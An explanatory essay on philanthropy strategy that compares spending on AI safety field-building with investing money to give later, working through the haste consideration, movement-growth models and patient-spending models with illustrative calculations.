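# Does early spending on building the AI safety field grow faster than invested capital?

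## What exactly is being compared?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Many of the field's early members and much of its early money came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and carry out the most effective ways to help others. Some of them came to the field through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

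A donor who wants to lower the risk from AI can fund direct work, meaning the research and policy work itself. She can also fund field-building, which is meant to enlarge or shape the field by training and recruiting people, founding organisations and setting norms. In older writing, the same activity is called "movement building" when it is aimed at a social movement such as effective altruism. Or she can invest the money and give a larger sum later, which supporters call patient philanthropy.

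Writers on the timing of donations often compare direct work with investing. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* compares spending more now, which gives a better chance of finishing enough research if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives soon, with spending later, which can pay for more research in total. Field-building complicates this choice because the money is spent now but works somewhat like an investment. The benefit comes later and, if things go well, is larger than what went in.

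### What the money buys

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs in the field. MATS is a fellowship that trains new researchers. The Tarbell Fellowship teaches writers the fundamentals of AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms, which gives people who would never have applied for a research post a way into the field. 80,000 Hours also counts university groups, shared offices, conferences and podcasts as field-building, along with the grantmaking that supports them.

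### What the market pays, and the case for waiting

In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, William MacAskill (2019) put the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 7 per cent a year after inflation over the past century. He thought this was almost certainly too high as a forecast, because the index did unusually well in that period and a hundred years of data may miss a small yearly chance of catastrophic loss. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* cites a 2025 report by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton that puts the return on shares worldwide at about 5.2 per cent a year after inflation over 125 years. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $1.97 at 7 per cent and $1.66 at 5.2 per cent.

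The case for patience starts with compounding. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) gives the example of $1,000 that grows at 5 per cent a year and reaches about $125,000 in a century. Philip Trammell, the economist interviewed, added that later donors will know more (nobody two hundred years ago could have known that bed nets were a good buy) and that the present is unlikely to be the moment when money does the most good. MacAskill adds an argument he calls "watch then pounce". Suppose the best charity today has a cost-effectiveness of 1, and each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a new opportunity with a cost-effectiveness of 2. A donor who waits up to seven years has a 52 per cent chance of finding one, and 0.52 × 2 is 1.04, slightly better than giving at once. Waiting comes out ahead even though, in his example, the ordinary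 opportunities get 20 per cent worse in every year without a discovery.

Waiting to spend also has risks. War or confiscation can wipe out a fund, its trustees can lose interest in the founder's aims, and it may be too late to solve the problem when the money arrives. The choice also depends on how other donors spend. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who differ in patience and finds that in the simplest settings the more patient ones spend nothing early and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

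### Why field-building might compete with the market

Many charities could claim a high return on the good they do. MacAskill cites studies in which poor families earned 30 to 39 per cent a year on unconditional cash transfers, far above stock market returns. He argues that a donor should not compare the two rates, because an investor puts each year's gain back into the best investment she can find, while the families spend their gains as they see fit. The benefits of a transfer spread through the economy and eventually grow no faster than the world economy, at about 2.25 per cent a year. The high early return does add a fixed benefit, but the donor gets it whether she gives now or later.

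He makes one exception, for organisations that raise more for the donor's favoured causes than they cost to run. The money goes to people who share the donor's aims and may spend part of it on more fundraising, so the return can compound. His example was Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its lowest estimate was that each dollar spent on it sent six dollars to the charities it recommends. That figure deserves some caution because it is the organisation's own, and MacAskill co-founded the organisation and was running it when he wrote.

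AI safety field-building may qualify for the same exception, mostly through the people it recruits. A researcher who joins the field can train others, start an organisation or win over a funder, and the earlier she joins, the longer she has to do it (effective altruists call this the haste consideration). Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that it is easy to overestimate such returns, for two reasons. First, recruits have to keep recruiting or saving, because the compounding stops after one round if they all go straight into direct work. Second, investment generally creates new resources, while recruitment diverts people from what they would otherwise have done, and the easiest people to recruit are often those already inclined to do something similar.

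### A strong claim and a modest one

The strong form of the claim is that field-building always beats investing while a field is young. It is hard to find anyone who defends it in quite those words. *Raid the Vault*, an essay about charitable foundations in general, comes close when it suggests that giving now may earn "a return that no market can match", because the organisations that receive the money build up their capacity sooner. Within AI safety, *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, in part because good programmes can now reach young people who are still choosing what to do. But that is a claim about urgency, and it depends as much on the American electoral calendar as on recruitment.

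The modest form of the claim is that the best available field-building opportunities return more than the market. MacAskill holds roughly this view. He ranks whether a donor can invest in a movement's growth, and how good that opportunity is, among the most important considerations. He also warns that if a fundraising charity really earns such returns, other donors will notice and it may no longer need money.

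The modest claim is much easier to defend, but a funder can't use it to decide how to spend her next million dollars without an estimate of what that million would add.

### Different units

An investment returns money. Its owner can read off its value on any day, and she can move it to another cause if she changes her mind about AI. Field-building returns people, influence and later donations, and nobody quotes a price for these. A funder who wants to compare the two needs an exchange rate, and the natural one is what she would be willing to pay for the result. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and brings in four researchers who would otherwise have done something else, and the funder would have paid $200,000 for each of them to join, over and above their salaries. Then each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of people. (These numbers are invented.)

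The exchange rate depends on what the field is short of. A trained researcher whom nobody can afford to employ adds little, and so does a grant budget with nobody good to spend it on. 80,000 Hours thinks the field is currently short of skilled people, because some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for, and the best candidate is often well ahead of the second best. If so, a strong recruit is worth far more than another average applicant, who would add very little.

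### What the next dollar adds

The average return on field-building is everything it has achieved divided by everything it has cost. The marginal return is what one more dollar adds, and only the marginal return matters when deciding whether to spend that dollar. The two can differ widely. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. One more research place may well add less than the average one did, while a place for someone who can manage projects or run an organisation may add more. 80,000 Hours describes a policy fellowship at the institute IAPS that drew thousands of applications in one round, but when IAPS advertised for someone to help run it, only a few qualified people applied. Extra money spent there on attracting more fellows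 would probably have been wasted.

The return also has to be counterfactual, which means subtracting whatever would have happened without the spending. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Many of them were probably on their way already, so BlueDot can't take credit for all of those careers. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, which comes to nearly 100 careers, still a lot for a staff of seven. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the total would be about 20 careers at 2 per cent and about 300 at 30 per cent. Even a well-measured figure would be an average over BlueDot's whole history, and the next dollar it spends might achieve more or less.

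### A formula

With those cautions, the comparison fits on two lines:

- A dollar invested for T years becomes (1 + r)^T, where r is the yearly return after inflation.
- A dollar of field-building becomes k(1 + g)^(T − L).

Here k is the value, in dollars, of the resources the dollar adds beyond what would have happened anyway. L is the number of years before those resources become useful, since people need time to train. After that they grow at a yearly rate g, which accounts for drift, when recruits leave the field or come to pursue aims other than the funder's.

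Take r = 7 per cent, g = 15 per cent, L = 2 and T = 10. The invested dollar becomes 1.97. The resources that field-building adds grow for eight years and multiply by 3.06. Field-building therefore wins if k is greater than 1.97 / 3.06, or about 0.64. It could lose a third of its value on the first day and still come out ahead. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the answer moves a good deal when they change:

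| Inputs | Invested dollar | k needed for field-building to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 7%, g = 15%, L = 2, T = 10 | 1.97 | 0.64 |
| Same, but r = 5.2% | 1.66 | 0.54 |
| Same, but L = 4 | 1.97 | 0.85 |
| Same, but T = 5 | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| Same, but g = 7% | 1.97 | 1.14 |
| Same, but g = 0% | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Same, but g = −5% | 1.97 | 2.97 |

Most of the disagreement is about g. If g stays above r forever, field-building eventually wins however small k is, and this is about the only way the strong claim could be true. With the inputs in the first row, even a programme that turned each dollar into ten cents' worth of people would overtake the market after 36 years, but by then those people would have had to multiply more than a hundredfold. At some point growth levels off (saturation) because most of the people who could be recruited have been. If g is below r, the market wins in the long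 run, and field-building can be ahead before then only if k is large.

In the formula, g covers only the further people and money brought in by the recruits that a donor's spending adds, so the field's past growth rate is not a measure of it. 80,000 Hours describes the field's growth as 3,000 per cent in eight years, or about 54 per cent a year. That figure includes some people who came because large language models got them interested in AI, and who would have come whether or not a given donor had paid for a given course.

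k also depends on more than the number of people who join the field. Each newcomer adds less value if growth lowers the field's average quality or shared understanding (dilution). Early research directions or norms can also persist after better ones are available (lock-in), which can make early spending worth much more than it cost or do lasting damage, depending on which directions persist. k can even be negative. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that field-builders sometimes steer people into less useful or harmful work, or put off the most capable people they meet, though it thinks these outcomes are much rarer than the good ones.

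The formula also assumes that a dollar buys as much in year T as it does today. There is some evidence on this for aid to the very poor. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* points out that incomes at the threshold of the world's poorest tenth rose by 2.62 per cent a year over 35 years, more slowly than shares did, so an invested donation grew relative to the incomes of the people it was meant to help. The paper concedes that no such figure exists for the cost of reducing existential risk.

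People who think about AI disagree even on whether a philanthropic dollar will do more or less later. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* predicts that philanthropic money will grow faster than investments, so each dollar will count for less later. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, the guests on Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, discuss the possibility that a later dollar could do more, because organisations will no longer struggle to hire once AI can substitute for human labour.

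If the cost of the same work rises by 7 per cent a year, an invested dollar buys no more work later than it does now, and the k that field-building needs in the first row of the table falls from 0.64 to 0.33. If the cost falls by 3 per cent a year, the k needed rises to 0.87. These figures probably understate the gap between the two predictions. A large inflow of new money would make trained people scarcer and more valuable, whereas AI systems that could do their jobs would make them less valuable.

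## Why might early recruitment compound, and what happens when growth levels off?

Whether field-building beats the market depends mostly on g, the rate at which new people and money bring in more of both. The best-known argument that g is high is Matt Wage's *The haste consideration* (2012), published on the 80,000 Hours blog. Wage considered how long an effective altruist who put all her effort into persuading others to become effective altruists would need to find one person at least as good at improving the world as she is. He thought most people could do it in less than two years if they were strategic about it.

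He then compares two worlds:

- In the waiting world, she does nothing altruistic for two years and then spends the rest of her life improving the world as much as she can.
- In the recruiting world, she spends the two years on persuasion and finds one recruit who is at least as good as she is, and who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. Then she stops, and does nothing altruistic ever again.

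The recruit starts work on the same day as the altruist in the waiting world and, by assumption, does at least as much good from then on, so the recruiting world turns out at least as well. Two years of recruiting are therefore worth at least as much as everything else the altruist would have done in her life, and more than any two later years. Wage concludes that resources for improving the world are vastly more valuable early than late. He adds that spending the first several years of a career on study, with no altruistic work, is therefore a major drawback.

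Many people object that the altruist who waits might later recruit ten people. Wage answers that the recruit is at least as good as she is, and so will do something at least as valuable as recruiting those ten.

That is logically correct, but it depends heavily on the phrase "at least as good". The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example that shows why, in a comment that Brian Tomasik reproduces in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*. Suppose only four people are interested, and one could persuade all of them either early or late. If an altruist waits two years and then persuades all four, five people end up doing the work. If she instead recruits one of the four and then stops, that recruit persuades the other three, and only four people end up doing the work. The recruit can be just as capable as she is and still achieve less. Wage's argument holds while there are plenty of people left to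 persuade, and it gets weaker as they run out.

### The return it implies

In real life the altruist would not stop after two years, so there would be two people where there had been one. Tomasik writes this as a rate of return r, with (1 + r)^N = 2, where N is the number of years it takes to find one recruit like yourself. For N = 2 the return is about 41 per cent a year. Other values of N give very different answers:

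| Years to find one recruit | Implied yearly return | What one person becomes in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 1,024 |
| 2 | 41% | 32 |
| 3 | 26% | 10 |
| 5 | 15% | 4 |
| 10 | 7% | 2 |

If each person in a movement takes ten years to recruit one more, the movement grows about as fast as the S&P 500 has. Wage gave no data for his figure of two years, and recruiting would also have to keep taking only two years as the movement grows. That can't last long, because a movement that started with one person and doubled every two years would have more than eight billion members after 66 years.

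Some readers thought this looked like a pyramid scheme. Ord replied that the comparison fails because nobody in a movement profits from the people below them. He instead compared a young movement to a young company. Google's founders could have spent all their time writing code, but it made sense to spend some of it hiring programmers and some hiring people whose job was to hire. He thought it "pretty solid and uncontroversial" that movement building could easily be the most important work at the start.

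He added that a movement which only recruits people to recruit more people won't grow much, and guessed that perhaps half of an organisation's time should go to direct work. If he is right, the cost of each recruit should include some of the cost of direct work, and the return on recruiting is lower than the table implies. He also distinguished the case for growing from the case for growing soon. A founder should hire people, for example, but whether to hire them this year or next depends on how quickly good candidates run out.

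### Ten million now or twenty million later

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety research organisations, wrote in MIRI's *Why Now Matters* (2015) that he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. Money that doubles in five years grows by about 15 per cent a year, so he must have thought that having the money early was worth at least that annual return. He was raising funds for MIRI at the time, which is a reason to treat the figure as a statement of confidence more than a measurement.

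Soares expected large funders to enter the field. The US National Science Foundation looked like it might start funding AI safety research, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell already had some money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Soares also thought early growth was worth more than late growth, because researchers agreed little on how to approach the problem, and those who started first could help set the methods and agenda for everyone else.

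The chance to shape a young field is a form of compounding, since later researchers build on earlier work, but the arrival of other funders is not. It makes a later dollar less useful only if those funders will have already paid for the best work, and it may not make an early dollar more useful. Tomasik points out that if $20 million is certain to arrive later, giving $1 million now may be much like adding it to the later sum. He thinks the early money matters more if it helps bring in the later money, or if it gives MIRI more say over what the field does once the later money arrives.

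He also warns against treating Soares's preference as a general rule. Subtracting a 5 per cent return on shares leaves a premium of about 10 per cent a year for giving early. Over thirty years, that premium would make an early dollar 17 times as valuable, but he doubts that a dollar given in 1970 did 17 times as much good as one given in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. New opportunities replace old ones, much as an investor who misses one undervalued company can find another. Missing an early opportunity therefore matters less for a donor who will move between causes than for one who has settled on AI safety.

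Soares's trade also assumed that MIRI knew what to spend the early money on. In 2015 MIRI wanted to expand its research, but by the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it expected policy and communications to take priority over research.

### A curve that flattens

Tomasik's main objection to Wage is a short series of numbers. He imagines a quantity that grows like this over 23 periods:

1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, 50, and then 50 in every period that remains.

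His example is total wealth, but he applies the same reasoning to social movements. With a head start of one period, the series begins at 2 and reaches 50 one period sooner, which raises its total from 884 to 933, or by 5.5 per cent. Someone who saw only the first few periods would see the quantity nearly doubling each time, and might wrongly conclude that the head start would double everything that followed.

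The 5.5 per cent gain is a share of the total over the whole series, most of which comes long after growth has stopped. If only the field's size at some fixed date matters, the gain can be much larger or disappear. The table treats the numbers as the size of a field and also shows the total work done by each date, assuming each person does one unit of work per period.

| Period | Size: no head start → head start | Total work so far: no head start → head start |
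| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 → 7 (+75%) | 7 → 13 (+86%) |
| 5 | 14 → 24 (+71%) | 28 → 51 (+82%) |
| 7 | 36 → 46 (+28%) | 88 → 133 (+51%) |
| 9 | 50 → 50 (no gain) | 184 → 233 (+27%) |
| 23 | 50 → 50 (no gain) | 884 → 933 (+5.5%) |

Tomasik thinks the arrival of AGI could be such a date. If AGI locks in certain values, then attempts to influence those values matter a great deal before it arrives and hardly at all afterwards. A year's head start would be worth a lot if the movement were still growing quickly when AGI arrived, but little if its growth had leveled off long before.

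He means the amount of support at that moment, which is shown in the middle column of the table. For a research field, the right column may be more relevant because results accumulate. By period 9, a field that started one period early is no larger but has done 27 per cent more work. If the goal is to have enough capable people in governments and AI companies when the critical decisions come up, the middle column applies, and the head start has gained nothing by then.

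Tomasik believes that even the flattening curve is too optimistic, because most past social movements no longer exist. Some achieved their goals, as the movement to abolish slavery did in rich countries, and others lost people's attention, as Occupy Wall Street did. Starting such a movement earlier may only bring forward its peak and decline. Effective altruism may be an example. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes, but rejects, the view that effective altruism is a "legacy movement set to fade away" as AI safety rises. But a donor who cares about AI safety would lose little from this decline if the people and money moved to AI safety before effective altruism shrank.

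Tomasik gives another reason not to rush. Suppose an activist movement in the 1970s was growing by 50 per cent a year. By Wage's reasoning, a year of one person's work in 1975 was worth 58 years of work in 1985 and more than 190,000 in 2005. Tomasik finds this hard to believe except, perhaps, for someone like Peter Singer, who helped to found the modern animal rights movement, and he presumes that the movement would have emerged in some form without Singer. This objection rests on intuition, but it points to a weakness in Wage's argument that doesn't depend on growth levelling off. If the later activists would have joined anyway, the early activist can't take credit for their work.

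An altruist can also learn by waiting. Tomasik writes that his estimates of various options' cost-effectiveness have changed by factors of 1.5, 3, 10 and even 100 as he studied them, and that some may change sign. Even 41 per cent a year is small compared with a change of that size. He recommends doing some work now while keeping plenty of time for reflection, since trying activism teaches a good deal about it.

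### Is most spending already investment?

In *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that most longtermist spending is investment for the community as a whole, so the usual contrast between spending and saving misdescribes what longtermists do with their money. Their spending pays for research, career development, books, websites and community building, in the hope of gaining more people, money and sympathy for longtermist ideas later. He was answering people who had accepted the case for patience and concluded that they should save, and he replied that the case for patience is a case for investing, which includes this kind of spending.

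Cotton-Barratt thought that longtermism had "vastly outperformed the stock market" over the previous twenty years in the resources it had gathered. He also guessed that quite a small share of longtermism's influence in 2070 would come from money that had sat in financial investments since 2020.

A community can grow faster than invested capital for twenty years and then run out of good opportunities to fund. He recognised this and wrote that the decision should depend on whether the best remaining opportunities are still good investments. He would not have wanted longtermists to give away all their money within a year, because the opportunities would get much worse before they finished. Some spending is not investment. His deliberately cartoonish example is a gift to the leading AI company to extend its lead and make the race less competitive, which may reduce a risk without adding anyone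 to the community.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with much of this but was more doubtful that ordinary direct work builds a movement. He thought people who want more of something usually do better to aim at it directly, though there are exceptions, such as the research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Another commenter, Max Daniel, set out an objection to Cotton-Barratt and then answered it himself. The objection runs as follows:

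1. A community can outgrow the economy only for a limited time, because at most it could come to control everything.
2. Spending on its growth now therefore only moves a fixed period of fast growth to an earlier date.
3. If benefits count equally whenever they occur, moving that period earlier is worth nothing.
4. A donor who waits a year, on the other hand, earns a year of market returns before the fast growth begins.

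By this reasoning, it would always be better to wait. MacAskill applied much the same reasoning to cash transfers. Daniel thought it was right about transfers but "mostly flawed" as an objection to building a longtermist community, because what matters is who controls the resources once the fast growth is over. A household that receives cash buys an iron roof, the seller buys tools, and the money ends up with people who have no connection to the donor's aims. New longtermists would still share those aims, and could put their resources in the stock market or whatever else looked best at the time.

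Some invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Let field-building earn 20 per cent a year for ten years, after which the opportunity is used up. The market earns 7 per cent throughout, and the world economy grows at MacAskill's figure of 2.25 per cent. After twenty years, a dollar has become:

- 7.7, if it goes into field-building at once and the proceeds then spread through the economy;
- 12.2, if it goes into the market for ten years and into field-building for the next ten;
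- 12.2, if it goes into field-building at once and the recruits then invest the proceeds in the market.

In Daniel's reply, the early donor ends up with 12.2 instead of 7.7, which only matches the donor who waits, because the two returns multiply to the same total in either order. As he put it, she has only moved the good years to the front, rather than earning the higher return forever. That helps if she needs the resources sooner, since after ten years she has 6.2 and the donor who waited has 2.0. It also helps if the chance of fast growth will be gone by then.

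Even the tie depends on the recruits using the resources at least as well as the donor's future self would. Daniel doubted that this was easy to achieve. For example, some AI safety researchers might be unwilling or unable to move to climate change if it turned out to matter much more. He counted such researchers as only partly an investment, along with recruits who preferred to spend everything at once or who drifted from the donor's aims faster than she would. Cotton-Barratt agreed and said he hadn't had the point clearly in mind when he wrote. Daniel acknowledged that money in a fund has to reach people with the right aims too.

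Researchers' inability to do other work matters less to a donor who cares only about AI safety, but she still needs them to move within the field as its problems change. Another commenter, abergal, thought that over short periods good people were more flexible than money, because they could either earn or do direct work, while longtermists were struggling to turn money into direct work.

### Growing sooner or growing larger

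Daniel mentioned another way the objection could fail. Longtermism might eventually reach 10 per cent of the world's people if efforts to spread it began now, but only 5 per cent if they began in fifty years. Early spending would then raise the eventual share as well as bring growth forward, though he noted that starting early could instead lower that share.

Cotton-Barratt had already examined the difference between timing and final size in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). His model places everyone on a graph with two axes. The horizontal axis, awareness, is how much a person knows about the movement. The vertical axis, inclination, is how favourably they see it, or would if they knew more. Nearly everyone starts on the left. As people learn about the movement they shift to the right, and some also move up or down a little. Members are at the top right, and informed opponents are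 at the bottom right. More members spread awareness faster, while more opponents make newcomers less likely to approve.

The model has four possible end states:

- Saturation, where the movement has enough people to do all the useful work and has no need to grow.
- Collapse, where people turn against the movement or lose interest in it.
- Controversy, where almost everyone knows about it and only some support it, as with abortion.
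- Acceptance, where support becomes normal, as with the removal of lead from consumer products.

(His "saturation" is about running out of work. In the forum discussion of *How valuable is movement growth?*, a commenter pointed out that the curve can flatten in the same way when a movement runs out of people it can reach efficiently, which is the more common meaning and the likelier problem for AI safety.)

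In the saturation and acceptance scenarios, the final size is fixed, so recruitment only changes how soon the movement reaches it. Cotton-Barratt calculates the gain as the final size minus the current size, multiplied by the time saved. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will end up at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day. This adds a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 250 person-years, which is 25 person-years per recruit. The figure depends heavily on the final size, and he puts it at 2.5 person-years if the movement stops at 20,000 people and 2,500 if it reaches ten million.

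The same formula gives Tomasik's result. His movement starts at 1, ends at 50 and saves one period, so the gain is (50 − 1) × 1 = 49, the difference between 933 and 884. Tomasik compares this gain with everything the movement will ever do and gets 5.5 per cent. It looks very large when compared, as Cotton-Barratt does, with the one extra recruit needed to produce it.

To choose between recruiting now and recruiting later, a donor can compare an extra recruit now with one a period later. An extra person in the second period raises the field from 2 people to 3, which moves the growth curve forward by about half a period and adds about 24 units of work, half as much as in the first period. In the fifth period, when the field has 14 people, one more moves it forward by only a tenth of a period and adds 3.6 units. When growth follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the value of one more recruit falls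 each year at the rate at which the field is growing. A donor who earns 7 per cent in the market, and can recruit people later at the same cost, should therefore recruit now for as long as the field is growing by more than 7 per cent. Levelling off limits how much an early recruit can achieve, but it weakens the case for recruiting early less than one would conclude from Tomasik's 5.5 per cent figure.

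That conclusion holds only if the field's own members cause its growth. Cotton-Barratt warns that an extra recruit could matter much less over the long run if growth comes mainly from outside, such as from a new technology, political events or people arriving from a related movement. AI safety has had all of these to some degree. If half of the newcomers join because of language models, whatever the field does, an extra member today speeds up growth by much less than the field's growth rate implies. He also notes that recruits may be people who were about to join anyway. Persuading ten of them to sign up doesn't move the field's whole growth curve earlier, and he would cut the value of such outreach by up to a factor of ten.

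He applied the formula to effective altruism as it stood in 2015, with about 3,000 members who each did $5,000 worth of direct work a year. He estimated that one more member would add $700,000 worth of direct work, or about $300,000 after allowing for later work being less valuable and for the good that recruits might have done anyway. He said the inputs were "basically pulled out of my head". Most of the $700,000 comes from a one-in-ten chance that the movement would reach something like 50 million people. With his middle guess of a million members, the same calculation gives about $200,000, and with 50,000 members it gives about $16,000.

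In the controversy state, fast recruitment can do harm because final size can change depending on how people feel about the movement once they have heard of it. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that will one day reach a million. A publicity stunt would bring in 300 people, a month's worth of growth, but put off 1 per cent of everyone who might ever join. That is a loss of only 100 people at the movement's current size, but 10,000 at full size. Growing a month sooner adds about 82,500 person-years of work, while losing 10,000 people for twenty years removes 200,000.

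Small improvements in how people see the movement can help in the same way. Suppose that in a population of about a billion, only the roughly 72,000 people who are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average would join. If the movement presented itself a little better and the threshold fell to 3.7, another 35,000 would join. He concludes that a movement which may end in controversy should usually care more about its reputation than about how fast it grows. Avoiding collapse could matter even more, because a collapse would end the movement.

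For existential risk, which includes the risk from advanced AI, Cotton-Barratt thought that a shortage of credible direct work was holding back growth. People are slow to join a field when they see nothing useful to do in it. Good research on the problem could therefore be among the best ways to recruit, and could make the field grow sooner and end up larger. This fits Ord's guess about spending half the time on direct work. An early AI safety donor also faced a less sharp choice between research and field-building if she funded research that outsiders would find convincing. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that large movements spend more effort on coordination, so doubling a movement's size may add much less than double the value.

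### Did experience refute the haste consideration?

Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey's *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* declared that nobody in effective altruism seemed to believe it any more. His main reason was that movements run out of susceptible people, so earlier outreach only brings a movement to its full size sooner. He put effective altruism's growth at more than 50 per cent a year around 2010 and about 10 per cent a year in 2018 to 2020. (He also complained that recruits' views harden, but later conceded that this doesn't count against haste as such.)

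The slowdown is evidence that a whole movement cannot keep up Wage's rate of 41 per cent, but it is weaker evidence about why growth slowed. A movement can run out of likely recruits, or its organisers can choose to grow more slowly so that newcomers understand its ideas. If 10 per cent was the right figure, recruitment was still slightly ahead of a 7 per cent return in the simple model above, before allowing for drift or rising recruitment costs.

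Carey wrote that he had seen similar patterns in AI safety, but the later record counts against this. The field probably would not have grown as much as 80,000 Hours reports up to 2025 if it had already been close to its full size. The haste consideration depends on a separate question, which is how much of that growth came from the field's own recruiting.

Another of his reasons was that individual recruiters find it much easier to recruit their best friends than their other friends, and easier to recruit friends of friends than people further removed. Recruiting also gets harder after university. The people who did the most good with him or because of him were mostly close friends from school and from his local group for readers of the online forum LessWrong. His early recruiting efforts seemed to him potentially much more valuable than his own direct work, while his more recent ones seemed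 less valuable.

One person's memories can't establish a general rate, but the pattern is plausible, and it undermines the assumption that each new recruit takes another two years. The first might take six months and the fourth ten years. A movement can still keep growing, because every newcomer has best friends of her own. Long-run growth depends on how many people each recruit brings in over a lifetime. If the average is above one, numbers keep rising until the circles of friends begin to overlap. If it is one half, a single recruit leads on average to half a person, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two people including the first. That would double the value of a recruit without producing compound growth.

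Carey's advice to students reflects this. He thinks some of them should spend about one month of full-time work on recruiting, and others about a year. The strongest students, who might become distinguished academics or policymakers, may do better to prepare for those careers instead, although Wage had counted years of study as a major drawback.

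## What do formal models recommend?

Carey's advice is for a student deciding what to do with a few months. A funder with a large endowment has a harder problem, because she has to decide every year how much to spend on recruitment, how much to spend on direct work and how much to leave invested, and each choice changes what she can do later. The formula k(1 + g)^(T − L) describes a single dollar and leaves out most of this. Formal models describe the whole fund and the whole movement together, and researchers use them to look for the spending plan that gives the best result.

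### When money can't buy recruits

One of the simplest models appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, as a reply to several posts about investing in order to give later. It tracks three quantities:

- N, the number of longtermists
- P, the number of people who aren't longtermists yet but are open to becoming so
- M, the movement's money

Each year the movement converts X people from P, at a fixed cost of c dollars each, and invests whatever it doesn't spend. The quantities then change as follows:

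- new N = N + X
- new P = P − X + a × (new N)
- new M = (M − cX) × (1 + r) + yearly income

The aim is to have as many longtermists as possible in one critical year. X can't exceed P or the number of people the movement can afford.

In the model, money can turn an open person into a longtermist, but people become open only through contact with existing members, each of whom makes *a* people open per year. The post's author, for example, knew of no good way to spend money to turn today's political leaders into longtermists, but thought that if the movement became large, young members or members' children might one day hold those positions.

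The model came without any real data, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 members and 100 open people, and each member makes 0.2 more people open each year. The movement receives $1 million a year, converting someone costs $10,000, and the market pays 7 per cent. If the movement saves everything for ten years, it has $15.8 million, enough to convert 1,578 people. But only 300 people are open by then, so it ends up with 400 members and nearly $13 million it can't use. If it instead converts everyone it can each year, it ends up with about 1,240 members. It still saves a good deal under this plan, because only 40 people are open after the first round, and it invests 60 per cent of its income that year.

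The result changes if people also become open without contact with members, as some do in AI safety because of language models. The last column of the table adds 100 such people a year.

| Plan | Members after ten years | With 100 more open people a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convert people as soon as possible | 1,238 | 1,200 |
| Save everything until the last year | 400 | 1,400 |
| Convert 100 at once, then save until the last year | 600 | 1,581 |

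With the extra people, money becomes the scarce resource, so earning interest is worthwhile. Converting people as soon as possible even produces slightly fewer members than before, because the movement spends every dollar immediately and earns no interest. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, early recruitment matters less when growth comes from outside.

Michael Dickens, who had written about the case for investing, corrected two problems in the original model. First, the model forced the movement to either spend or invest its whole income each year, and the best plan alternated between years of spending and years of investing. Dickens thought the alternation was an artefact of this rule, and that a movement free to split its income would spend a fixed proportion of it every year. Second, a bug in the code added the new value of an investment to the old balance instead of replacing it, so with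 a 7 per cent return $100 would have become $207 rather than $107. The author accepted both corrections, but the main conclusion did not change. Reaching the largest possible membership can require some early spending on recruitment, though a large share of the money should often stay invested.

### What a recruit is worth

Trammell agreed that this model illustrated the point, but thought control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best path over time, would be a better tool. He was already mentoring Nuño Sempere on a model that used it. Sempere finished a draft in September 2020, and the revised version is Sempere and Trammell (2021), *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*.

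In the 2020 draft, a movement has capital K and members N. Members can do direct work, recruit others, or earn to give, which means taking a paid job and donating part of the salary. The movement spends D dollars a year on direct work and B on recruitment. Its capital and membership then change like this:

- yearly change in K = rK − D − B + w × (members earning to give)
- yearly change in N = −dN + A × (√B × √recruiters)^0.44

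Here w is what each earner donates, d is the share of members who leave or die each year, and A measures how easy recruitment is. The movement chooses D, B and its members' jobs to maximize the value from direct work over all future time, discounted at 0.5 per cent a year.

Sempere's example starts with $10 billion and 100,000 members. Capital earns 6 per cent a year. Each member donates $2,000, or 5 per cent of a $40,000 salary, and the donation rises by 3 per cent a year. Each year, 5 per cent of members leave and recruitment gets 1 per cent easier. Sempere based the cost of recruitment on an imagined group of five people who could recruit another five in a year on a budget of $20,000. He said that further work could find more realistic values.

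In the long run, the membership in this example grows by 2.96 per cent a year. To see why, call its growth rate g. If membership grows steadily, the number of recruiters also grows at g, and the budget per recruiter rises with wages at 3 per cent. The two inputs together (the part in brackets in the equation) therefore grow at g + 1.5 per cent. Raising them to the power 0.44 cuts that growth rate to 0.44 of its size, and recruitment also gets 1 per cent easier each year. This gives:

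g = 1% + 0.44 × (g + 1.5%), so 0.56g = 1.66%, and g = 2.96%.

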